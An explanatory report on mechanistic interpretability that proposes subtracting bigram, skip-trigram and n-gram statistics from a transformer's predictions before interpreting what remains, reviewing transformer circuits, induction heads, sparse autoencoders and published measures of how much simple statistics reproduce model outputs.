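# Subtracting simple statistical mechanisms before interpreting what remains in a language model

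## The proposal and the background it needs

A language model reads text and predicts what comes next. Some of its predictions require only simple word counts. For example, "Obama" is a good guess after "Barack", and counting which words follow "Barack" in a large collection of newspapers would be enough to make it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give this pair as an example of the word-to-word statistics that models store.

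Other predictions need more context. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". Many words can follow "of", and a count that looks only at "of" returns the same list whatever the sentence is about. The answer depends on "Colosseum", five words earlier.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behavior. The work is slow, and a language model's internal activity mixes predictions that *simple statistics* (tables of counts and a few close relatives of such tables) can account for with predictions that they can't. The proposal is to account for the first kind with simple statistics, which takes little effort, and save the slower work of interpretation for the second.

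### Tokens, logits and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Other models split it differently. The examples below treat each word as one token for simplicity.

At each position in a text the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

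P(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the number cancels when they are normalized. A number added to only one logit multiplies that token's odds. For example, adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to the logit of "Rome" makes "Rome" twice as probable relative to every other token. Adding a table of statistics to the logits therefore multiplies the tokens' relative probabilities.

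The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave "Rome" a probability of one half, the surprisal is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the probability was one in a hundred, the surprisal is 4.6 nats. The average surprisal over a text is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this average. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a small model on simple children's stories to a loss of about 1.11 nats. This gives a perplexity of about 3, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens.

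### Estimating the next token from counts

An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last of them from the ones before it. Take a corpus of ten words: "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept". A unigram estimate uses no context at all. "The" makes up three words in ten, so it gets probability 0.3 everywhere. A bigram estimate uses the current token. "The" occurs three times, twice before "cat" and once before "mat", which gives

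P(cat | the) = 2/3 and P(mat | the) = 1/3.

A trigram estimate uses two tokens of context. After "the cat", the corpus has "sat" once and "slept" once, so each gets a probability of one half. For a context of any length, the estimate is the number of times the candidate token follows the context, divided by the number of times any token follows it.

Longer contexts give sharper predictions, but the data soon contains too few examples of each one. The pair "the slept" never occurs in the toy corpus, so its estimated probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite. One such pair in a test text makes the average surprisal infinite. *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models* (2016) describes a standard fix called interpolation, which mixes the estimates from contexts of several lengths, each with its own weight. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the method in *N-gram Is Back*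 (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022), subtracts a small discount from every count and reassigns the freed probability using the estimate from a shorter context.

With a discount of 0.5, the toy estimate for "cat" after "the" drops from 2/3 to 1/2 and the estimate for "mat" drops from 1/3 to 1/6, which frees a third of the probability. If that third is shared out by word frequency, "slept", which is one word in ten, rises from zero to 1/30 after "the". "Cat" and "mat" also get a share back, and the real method adjusts the counts for the shorter context. Falling back on a shorter context like this is called backoff.

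A long enough n-gram can sometimes get "Rome" right, since a big corpus may well contain "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome" word for word. But if the wording changes a little, the sequence may be new. Backoff then drops the earliest words first, including "Colosseum".

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. It first converts each token to a vector, a list of numbers, using an embedding table. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every later layer adds its output to the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream at each position contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

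A layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights only to the current and earlier positions, and uses those weights to bring information from them into the current position. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labor in which attention moves and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits.

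In the Colosseum prompt, the embedding at the final position represents only the token "of". Information about the Colosseum can reach that position only through attention. Without attention, a transformer could do no better than a bigram table.

Because every part adds to the same vector, the final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The unembedding is linear, so the logits can be split up in the same way. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes them as a sum with one term per component, plus one for the direct path from the token's embedding to the logits. This sum motivates the idea of subtracting a mechanism. However, transformers also rescale the vector at each layer (layer normalization), and the terms add up this way only once that scale is fixed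 for a given input. Later components also take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so deleting a term from the final sum is not the same as deleting its component from the network.

### Ablation, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use ablation to find out what a component does. They switch the component off and look at what changes. They can set its output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or swap in its output from another input. Lincroft and colleagues do this last kind of swap with the whole running vector at one position. They take the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and the model answers "Paris". Ferrando and colleagues warn that ablation can mislead, because zeros may push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, and other components sometimes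 compensate for the missing one.

Ablating a component tests whether a behavior depends on it, but not whether the component is enough to produce the behavior, because it may depend on other parts of the network. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) therefore propose also adding the component to a minimal, well-understood part of the model to see whether the behavior appears.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable task. One much-studied circuit centers on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Another head, in an earlier layer, prepares the information it needs. Suppose a story has a character named Barack Keller. When "Barack" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "Keller", even though "Obama" follows "Barack" more often across the corpus.

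Circuits need units to be made of, and single neurons make poor ones, since many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one answer. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, the vectors at some point inside it, from a few entries in a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths z, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary vectors to give an approximation of h. In the standard version, training minimizes

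‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

where λ sets how heavily the second term, which keeps most strengths at zero, counts against accuracy. Other versions simply cap the number of active entries. The dictionary entries are called features, and researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. For scale: Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, rebuild vectors of 768 numbers from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with dictionaries of 12,288 features, and in one set of SAEs only 30 of these are active at a time.

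The rebuilt vector is never exact. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a 16-million-entry dictionary, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### The argument in four premises

No single paper sets out the proposal, which has to be assembled from several lines of work, most of which had other aims. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) presents a forerunner, a recurrent network (a design older than the transformer) built to be interpretable. Its logits start from unigram log-probabilities, and longer histories then add corrections. Li and colleagues state the division of labor most clearly: let an n-gram model supply what it can with little computation, and train a neural model on the gap. They wanted to generate better text and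 adapt to new subject areas without much extra computation, not to make the model interpretable. Chang and Bergen isolate the part of a transformer that makes bigram predictions, but instead of subtracting it, they build on it by adding circuits one at a time. Dooms and Wilhelm come closest to the proposal. They give an SAE a separate store of one vector per token, so that its features no longer have to record which token is present.

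This report uses *remainder* for what is left once the simple statistics are removed. The more usual word, "residual", already has other uses in this field. It names the residual stream, and Li and colleagues call their training method residual learning. Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path as representing "a kind of 'residual'", meaning bigram statistics that the rest of the model fails to cover. That is nearly the opposite of the sense needed here, because their leftover is itself a simple statistic.

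Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Simple statistics reproduce much of what language models predict. This premise concerns outputs alone. Nguyen separates a description, which finds after the fact some rule that fits a prediction, from an explanation, which says in advance which rule will fit and why. The first premise needs only description.

2. Identifiable parts of the network compute these statistics. A model and a table of counts fitted to the same text may agree without working alike. If nothing inside the network corresponds to the table, one can still subtract the table from the outputs, but no mechanism has been removed.

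3. Researchers can take the statistics out so that a well-defined remainder is left. They might do this in the logits, in the activations or in the parameters, and the premise requires that what remains should not depend too much on arbitrary choices along the way.

4. The remainder is easier to interpret than the whole, and it matters more. These are separate claims, and either could hold without the other. The case for "matters more" starts from an oddity of the loss. The online essay *Dmitry's koan* points out that an n-gram model recovers most of the cross-entropy loss and yet does worse than even a very small transformer, and it treats such a model as an absurdly coarse "interpretation" of a modern one. On this view much of what makes a language model good lies in the modest stretch of loss that counting leaves over. It also matters what interpretability is for. Sharkey and colleagues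 list among its goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how they will act in situations nobody has tested, and the proposal assumes that a table of which word follows which will be of little help with either.

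## What counts as a simple statistical mechanism

A bigram statistic is a property of a corpus, whether or not a model was trained on it. A bigram mechanism is a part of a trained network that takes the current token and produces scores for the next one. A model can match the statistic without containing the mechanism, though people often confuse the two.

*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes two ways a model could complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". It could look up where the Eiffel Tower is and move that fact to the last position. Or it could add up two statistics: place names often follow "in", and "Paris" is more likely after "in" if "Eiffel" occurred earlier. Both methods give the same answer here, but they differ on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The Colosseum is in", where the second method still raises the score of "Paris"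 because "Eiffel" appears earlier.

We can't tell from the short prompt alone which method a model uses. We have to try other prompts or look at the weights. Elhage and colleagues looked at the weights, starting with the smallest possible transformers.

### A transformer with no layers

Their smallest model has no attention and no MLP. It converts the current token to a vector and the vector straight to logits. Write E for the embedding matrix, which has a column of numbers for each token, and U for the unembedding matrix, which has a row of numbers for each token. The score of a candidate b after the current token a is the dot product of two of these lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results):

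score of b after a = (b's row of U) · (a's column of E)

The whole model is therefore the matrix product UE, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

Training pushes this table toward bigram statistics because the model has nothing else to work with. For any current token a, the average surprisal is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which other tokens follow a in the training text. The ideal score of b after a is

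log P(b | a) + a constant for each a

and the constant cancels in the softmax. In the toy corpus about the cat, "cat" follows "the" twice as often as "mat" does, so the ideal table scores "cat" 0.69 higher.

A real model can't reach this ideal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. If the vectors have 768 numbers each, as in GPT-2 small, U and E together contain only about 77 million numbers. Their product has a rank of at most 768, so every token's list of scores is a mixture of the same 768 lists. Training has to find the mixtures with the lowest total surprisal, and the scores for some pairs will be wrong. The model also can't give zero probability to pairs that never occur, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and its scores are finite. Even the simplest transformer therefore contains a compressed and smoothed version of the bigram table.

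### One attention layer and its skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues next added a single attention layer, still without an MLP. They multiplied out the model's equation into a sum of paths from input to output. If the current token is b, the score of a candidate c is

UE score of c after b + sum over heads and positions of (attention from b to the token there) × (effect of that token on c)

Each head has two vocabulary-by-vocabulary tables. The query-key (QK) table gives the score that determines how strongly the current token attends to each earlier token. The output-value (OV) table gives how much an attended token raises or lowers the logit of each candidate next token. Together they describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "a … b → c". One example from these models is "Israel … K → nes", which begins "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

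Many of the patterns are a form of copying. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly raised the scores of the tokens they attended to. Some heads can copy a word even when it is tokenized differently the second time. Tokenizers often have a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front of it, but split the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, for instance after an opening quotation mark. At "R", these heads attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

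Elhage and colleagues concluded that a one-layer attention-only model is a bigram table combined with several sets of skip-trigrams, and that one can read them all from the weights without running the model. They acknowledged that the model is still hard to take in, since each head's OV table alone has about 2.5 billion entries.

The tables in the weights also differ from tables counted from text. A head can't store an arbitrary score for each combination of three tokens "a … b c", because one of its tables links a to b and the other links a to c. Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Both "in" and "at" must then attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". So the head also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues call these errors skip-trigram bugs and often found them. A skip-trigram table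 counted from text has almost no counts for "keep … in bay", so subtracting it would leave the bug in place, while subtracting the head's own contribution would remove it.

### Four strings that skip-trigrams can't predict

The description of one-layer models as bigrams plus skip-trigrams turns out to be too strong if one takes it literally. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, credits Shlegeris with the argument that these models can represent more than that. The argument needs only four strings:

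ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

The task is to predict the fourth letter from the first three. After A, the answer is T if the next letter is C and F if it is D. After B, the answers are swapped. This rule is an exclusive or (XOR).

No single letter predicts whether a string ends in T or F, because A, B, C and D each appear in one string that ends in T and one that ends in F. A bigram table can't predict the ending either, because the current token is always Q.

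Skip-trigrams do no better in combination, because their scores add up. Let a be the amount by which an A in the first position favors T over F when the current token is Q. Define b, c and d in the same way for the other letters, and let q be the contribution of Q itself. A correct model needs

- a + c + q > 0 for ACQT
- b + d + q > 0 for BDQT
- a + d + q < 0 for ADQF
- b + c + q < 0 for BCQF.

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0, but adding the last two gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0, and no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

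A one-layer transformer with two heads can nevertheless solve the task. The following settings work, where the scores are those for attention from Q:

| Token | Head 1: attention score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: attention score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | none | very high | none |
| B | very high | none | very low | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
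| Q | very low | none | very low | none |

On the input ACQ, A and Q get almost no attention in head 1, so nearly all of it goes to C, and the head raises T. In head 2, A takes nearly all the attention and has no effect on the output. The model correctly predicts T. On BCQ, the heads switch roles. B takes the attention in head 1, head 2 attends to C, and the model predicts F.

This works because a softmax turns a head's attention scores into weights that sum to one, just as it turns logits into probabilities. Any attention B gets is therefore unavailable to C. Even without extreme scores, B can get nearly all the attention the two share. If B scores 10 and C scores 0, B gets 99.995 percent of it.

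A and B decide the answer by switching one of the heads off, but this is hard to see from the skip-trigrams in these tables. "C … Q" raises T in one head and F in the other, with the same attention score, so the two entries seem to cancel. The entries for A and B seem irrelevant because neither letter directly affects any output. The same thing could happen in a language model. A head that makes related nouns more likely in news articles could attend to Python keywords whenever the text is computer code, and contribute nothing. Someone who listed only its largest skip-trigrams would find the nouns but miss that the head switches off in code.

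Elhage and colleagues note that attention weights depend on all the earlier tokens at once. Their sum of paths is exact for any given input if the attention weights for that input are held fixed, but it does not provide a single set of skip-trigram scores that applies to every input.

Adhikari trained small attention-only transformers on sequences with three names, such as "John Mary John", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. A one-layer model with one head split its probability about evenly between the two names, while one with two heads was always right. Adhikari counts this as another task that skip-trigrams can't do, which is true only if skip-trigrams ignore where a name occurred. If they include position, a simple sum can solve the task by raising the scores of the names in the first two places and lowering the score of the name in the third. The four strings are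 the better test because skip-trigrams fail on them even with positions included.

### The direct path of a deeper model

Deeper transformers still contain the product UE as their direct path from embedding to logits. This path is not simply the model's bigram table, for two reasons.

Besides the direct path from embedding to unembedding, other parts of the network also make predictions from the current token. An attention head can attend to the current position, and the MLPs process the current token's vector too. Training fits the sum of all these contributions to the text, so no single one has to match the bigram statistics. Elhage and colleagues observed that the direct path often seems to help with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack Obama".

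The second reason applies to models with tied embeddings, which use the same numbers for both matrices, so each token's row of U is also its column of E. The score of "Obama" after "Barack" is then the dot product of the two tokens' vectors, and so is the score of "Barack" after "Obama". Layer normalization aside, the table is symmetric, and the direct path can't favor "Barack Obama" over "Obama Barack", even though the first is common and the second hardly ever occurs. A token's score after itself is the squared length of its vector, so if all the vectors had the same length, no other token could score higher. A tied model that relied on its direct path alone would therefore tend to repeat itself, and the layers in between have to correct for this.

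Tied models are common. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma as examples. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep the two matrices separate. The Qwen3 family ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them in models of 8 billion or more. Interpretability researchers often work with small models, so they frequently encounter the symmetric case.

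Lopardo and colleagues also measured how much the input and output matrices differ when a model learns them separately. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. For each pair of matrices, they fitted the best linear map from one to the other, then took the cosine similarity of each token's vectors, which is 1 when the directions coincide. The untied model's input and output matrices had an average similarity of only 0.574. The tied matrix was closer to the untied model's output matrix (0.719) than to its input matrix (0.525). So the shared vectors in a tied model serve mainly to score next tokens, even though the early layers must also use them to represent the current token. The two versions of OLMo trained on different editions of a dataset, but a comparison of GPT-Neo and Pythia, which trained on the same text, supported the same conclusion.

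### Context-free tables from larger models

The first MLP is a borderline case. According to Elhage and colleagues, its input in a one-layer model has two parts, one from the current token's embedding and one that attention brings in. Given only the first part, the MLP would compute a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, which the unembedding would turn into scores for the next token. This computation is nonlinear, but all its results would still fit in a bigram table, which needn't be symmetric even if the embeddings are tied. It seems right to count it as a simple statistical mechanism. Chang and Bergen also found that the parameters behind bigram predictions sit mostly in the first MLP layer, so leaving it out would miss most of what should be subtracted.

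In a working model, however, the MLP applies its nonlinear function to the sum of the two parts. For a nonlinear function f, f(x + y) usually differs from f(x) + f(y), so no unique share of the output belongs to the current token.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, propose a way to split it regardless. A jet is a truncated Taylor series, the polynomial that approximates a function near a chosen point. For a layer with the input x + y, they take one jet around x and another around y and mix them with weights that sum to one:

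f(x + y) = w₁ × (jet of f at x) + w₂ × (jet of f at y) + leftover

At the lowest order, the two jets are f(x) and f(y). Expanding block by block splits a network with L blocks into up to 2^L paths from input to output, plus a leftover term. The paths that avoid attention depend only on the current token. Chen and colleagues evaluated the direct path and the paths through one MLP on the whole vocabulary, which gave them bigram tables without any text. For trigrams, they used paths through one attention head.

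Many of the results look sensible. In OLMo-7B, the path through the third MLP promotes adding "-ing" to the current token. Early in training, the highest-scoring pairs were nonsense such as "ICUirling". Later they included pairs like "at least", and the top ten stabilized around step 200,000 of 555,000. The score of "at least" first rose very high and then fell. The phrase presumably didn't become rarer in the training text, so the table in the weights changed while the corpus statistic did not.

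The trigram tables have weaker support. When Chen and colleagues ablated the heads in question, the logits dropped in every case, but by very different amounts. The drop was 0.157 for a head they linked to mathematical text, which lowers a token's odds by about 15 percent, and 0.0001 for a head they linked to "into account", which is practically nothing. Their method also pairs the current token with only one earlier token at a time, so it leaves out the competition for attention that solves the four-string task.

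The paths through MLPs also depend on the choice of weights and orders, so researchers who choose differently can extract different bigram tables from the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion isn't unique and that the leftover term generally doesn't vanish at higher orders. They describe their method as rewriting a network, which is a more modest aim than approximating it.

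A bigram table extracted from a language model can stay almost the same when the model's behavior changes a lot. Llama-2-7B scored 21.25 on a toxicity benchmark, and its chat version, fine-tuned with human feedback, scored 0. Yet the probability that the extracted table gives to a set of toxic word pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the chat model keeps its toxic knowledge, and on the hardest prompts it did produce toxic text 84 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the original. A simpler explanation also fits these figures, which is that fine-tuning changed other parts of the network and left the bigram paths almost unchanged.

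### Counting within the prompt

Induction heads are a different kind of borderline case because they draw on the prompt rather than the corpus. *What One Cannot, Two Can* treats them as equivalent to conditional k-grams, which match the last k tokens against earlier parts of the context and predict from what followed each match. With k = 1, this is a new bigram table for each prompt. In the story about Barack Keller, that table has an entry for "Keller" after "Barack" but none for "Obama".

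No table stored in the weights could replace induction heads. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Corpus statistics don't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The circuit also needs depth, because a head in an earlier layer has to record, at each position, which token came just before. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can*, a single layer can perform the same task only if it is exponentially large.

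*Attention with Markov* reports a similar divide in transformers trained on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Models with two or more layers developed induction heads and estimated the bigram probabilities from the context. Single-layer models that succeeded learned a fixed bigram table. One layer is enough to represent this table, but single-layer models often got stuck at unigram frequencies.

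Simple statistics here are tables fixed before the model sees the prompt. The "Ralph" pattern qualifies because it is an entry in a fixed skip-trigram table, even though it copies from the context. Induction heads don't qualify, so they belong to the remainder. A critic could fairly object that some of the remainder then still consists of counting.

### Similar words

Similarity of meaning is harder to classify. A table of raw counts treats "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated, and if one of them is rare, the table has little data on what follows it. A transformer builds its table from short vectors, so tokens with similar vectors get similar predictions. Bertolotti and Cazzola, in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, found that words with similar meanings tend to have similar input embeddings, and that words which appear in similar contexts tend to have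 similar output embeddings. The direct path can therefore give a sensible score to a pair of words that never occurred together in training. That score depends only on the current token, so it fits in a bigram table, even though counting pairs wouldn't have produced it.

Attention heads generalize in a similar way. The copying heads that Elhage and colleagues studied raise the score of the token they attend to and, less strongly, the scores of similar tokens. Each of these effects is a skip-trigram and could be subtracted, but subtracting them all would also remove a regularity that links many entries, namely that a text about one thing goes on to mention related things. Some people would call that regularity a statistic, while others would say it is the beginning of what they hope interpretability will explain.

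### What transformers can represent and what they learn

The tables so far use one or two tokens of context. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that for any n-gram model, whatever the value of n, some transformer gives every string exactly the same probability as the model does. The transformer can have a single layer with n − 1 heads, where each head looks at one of the n − 1 tokens that the prediction depends on. It can also have n − 1 layers with one head each, which pass tokens forward one position at a time. One layer with one head is enough if it packs all the relevant tokens into one vector and a more complicated network unpacks them.

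Svete and Cotterell conclude that there is no standard way to tell from individual components whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model. This complicates finding and removing the n-gram part of a network, because the same table of predictions could be stored in quite different places.

Svete and Cotterell's proofs cover idealized models that use either hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, or sparse attention, which can give a position a weight of exactly zero. They conjecture that the usual softmax attention, which always gives every position some weight, can approximate n-gram models whose strings have a finite average length, but they don't prove it. The networks they construct are also impractically large, because the final vector has an entry for every possible context. For a trigram model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, that means 2.5 billion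 entries.

In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether training finds such solutions. They generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 training strings from each, and compared how well various methods recovered the original model. They measured this by KL divergence, the average extra surprisal per string from using the learned model in place of the true one, so lower is better. In some of the random models the probabilities after each context were arbitrary, while in others they came from shared features of the tokens, so that similar contexts led to similar predictions. The table below gives selected results. The neural n-gram model in it is a small network that takes only the last n − 1 tokens as input.

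| Random n-gram model | Counting methods | Neural n-gram model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, 16 symbols, arbitrary | 50.35 | 90.01 | 86.38 |
| n = 6, 16 symbols, shared features | 3.11 | 1.63 | 3.68 |
| n = 8, 256 symbols, shared features | 67.64 | 9.06 | 16.89 |
| n = 12, 256 symbols, shared features | 89.90 | 11.20 | 33.99 |

When the probabilities were arbitrary, counting clearly beat the transformer. When they came from shared features, the two performed similarly on small problems, but the transformer did much better on large ones. A better fit was associated with more layers, more heads and, to a small degree, sparse attention.

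Real text contains both kinds of regularity. "Obama" following "Barack" is close to an arbitrary fact that has to be stored separately, while the tendency of a noun or an adjective to follow "the" holds for whole classes of words. The experiments suggest that transformers learn class-wide patterns more easily and that a table of counts helps most with arbitrary pairs, though they used at most 256 symbols and so carry over to language only loosely. This is an argument for giving a model a ready-made bigram table during training, as some researchers have done.

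## How much of a model's predictions simple statistics reproduce

Published figures for how much of a language model's behavior simple statistics can reproduce range from 24 to 98 percent. The models at the two extremes are fairly similar. Most of the spread comes from how researchers measured agreement, which statistics they used, and when in training they measured it.

### Measures of agreement

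In the toy corpus about the cat, the bigram table gives "cat" a probability of 2/3 and "mat" 1/3 after "the". Suppose a trained model gives "cat" 0.40, "mat" 0.35 and "slept" 0.25.

*Top-1 agreement* measures only whether the model and the table have the same most likely word. Here they do, so this counts as a complete match, even though the model gives a quarter of its probability to a word the table rules out. If the model shifted 0.03 of probability from "cat" to "mat", the two would no longer match, although the model's predictions would hardly have changed.

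*Variational distance* compares the whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and here it is 0.27.

*KL divergence*, the average extra surprisal from using one distribution to predict words drawn from another, depends on which distribution the words come from. It is 0.32 nats when the words come from the table and the model predicts them, but infinite when they come from the model and the table predicts them, because the model gives "slept" some probability and the table gives it none. Nguyen preferred variational distance partly for this reason.

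*Correlation* uses only the words that actually came next in a text, and measures whether words with high surprisal under the table also have high surprisal under the model. It ignores scale. If three words have surprisals of 2, 4 and 6 nats under the table and 1, 2 and 3 under the model, the correlation is perfect, yet the model's loss is half the table's. Squaring the correlation gives R², the share of the variance in one set of surprisals that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 means an R² of about one half. Any two decent predictors of English will correlate to some extent, because both give common words lower surprisal than rare ones.

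*Loss recovered* compares average losses:

share recovered = (baseline loss − loss of the statistics) ÷ (baseline loss − loss of the model)

The share of a model's performance that a simple statistic recovers depends on the baseline. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats, a bigram table 5.5 and a unigram table 7.3, while assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens gives 10.8. The bigram table recovers 68 percent of the model's improvement over equal probabilities, but 42 percent of its improvement over the unigram table. Researchers who replace part of a network, for instance with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, often use the loss after setting that part to zero as their baseline. Zeroing can raise the loss so much that almost any replacement looks good. If it raises the loss from 2 nats to 12, a replacement that gives a loss of 3 recovers 90 percent of the increase.

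Reducing the loss also gets harder as the loss falls. Nguyen trained models of different sizes for one pass over Wikipedia. The one with 160 million parameters reached a loss of 2.63 nats, and the one with 1.4 billion reached 2.26. Guessing uniformly over their vocabulary would give 10.39, so the small model achieves 95 percent of the large model's improvement over uniform guessing. The remaining 5 percent took almost nine times as many parameters. So an n-gram model can achieve most of the improvement and still do worse than a very small transformer.

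One remedy is to state how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. This conveys scale more accurately, but it requires a reliable curve relating compute to loss, and such curves are hard to fit.

### Picking the best rule for each prediction

The best-known figures for top-1 agreement, 79 and 68 percent, are Nguyen's. He compared transformers with several hundred rules based on counts from their training text. Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context, and can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. Take the context "the tired dog":

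- A rule that keeps all three words counts what followed "the tired dog".
- A rule that drops "tired" counts what followed "the dog".
- A rule with a wildcard in place of "tired" counts what followed "the", any single token and "dog", so "the brown dog" and "the furry dog" contribute as well.

Each rule turns its counts into probabilities as an ordinary n-gram model does. The three operations loosely imitate attention, because a head can attend to a token or ignore it, and sometimes a token's exact identity makes no difference. All the rules are tables fixed before the model reads the prompt, so they count as simple statistics here, although they go well beyond bigrams.

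One of the models had 160 million parameters and was trained on four passes over TinyStories, simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on one pass over 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each token in 100 new stories and ten new stretches of Wikipedia, Nguyen calculated the predictions of all the rules and selected the rule whose prediction was closest to the model's. He then checked whether that rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same token. He also tested a fixed backoff rule, which always uses the longest recent context that occurs in the training text, regardless of the model's prediction. The table shows the percentage of predictions on which the most likely tokens matched.

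| Statistics | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram table | 30.0 | 24.3 |
| Fixed backoff, up to 2 tokens of context | 42.5 | 36.8 |
| Fixed backoff, up to 7 tokens | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| Best plain n-gram, up to 7 tokens | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| Best rule, dropping allowed | 71.2 | 59.0 |
| Best rule, dropping and wildcards allowed | 78.9 | 67.7 |

The last three rows can't be used to forecast the model's next prediction, because selecting the rule requires knowing that prediction. The best plain n-gram uses the same counts as the fixed seven-token backoff rule and differs only in that the context length is chosen afterwards, which adds between 8 and 9 points. Allowing dropped tokens and wildcards adds another 14 or 15, but Nguyen had no method for choosing among these rules in advance, so nobody knows how much of that gain would remain if the rule had to be chosen first.

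Choosing the best rule after seeing the model's prediction can make agreement between them meaningless. If there were one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token a probability of 1, some rule would always match the model's top prediction. Nguyen guards against this by also reporting the variational distance between the rule's probabilities and the model's. A rule that puts all its probability on one token is at least 0.5 away from a model that splits its probability evenly between two, so such rules would do badly. Nguyen's actual rules do better, with an average distance of 0.27 on TinyStories when he selects them by that measure. On Wikipedia the average is 0.39, which means that even the best of several hundred rules places an average of 39 percent of the probability on different tokens than the model does.

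He calls the agreement on TinyStories remarkably high, given that the model correctly predicts the next token of a story only 69.6 percent of the time. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, which has to predict the next token without seeing it, but it does show that the rules share many of the model's mistakes. In one story, "Roxy loved to" is followed by "climb", but the model and its closest rule both favored "play". That rule looks up a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to".

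Nguyen found a partial way to tell in advance when a rule will fit. He trained five models on the same stories in different orders and compared their predictions for about six thousand contexts of seven tokens. Where the models agreed, some plain n-gram was usually close to their predictions, even if the full context was rare in the training text. Agreement between training runs therefore helps predict whether a rule will fit, but not which one, and measuring it requires training the model several times.

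### One formula for all words

A stricter test uses the same formula for every prediction. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports the results of this test on 1,418 model instances, counting each saved stage of training separately. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Many belonged to Pythia, a family of transformers that EleutherAI released with copies from throughout training. Others were reproductions of GPT-2, or small models with one of two newer non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV.

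The formula estimates the log-probability that a model gives to a word:

estimate = constant + a × (unigram log-probability) + b × (5-gram log-probability) + c × (similarity to the context)

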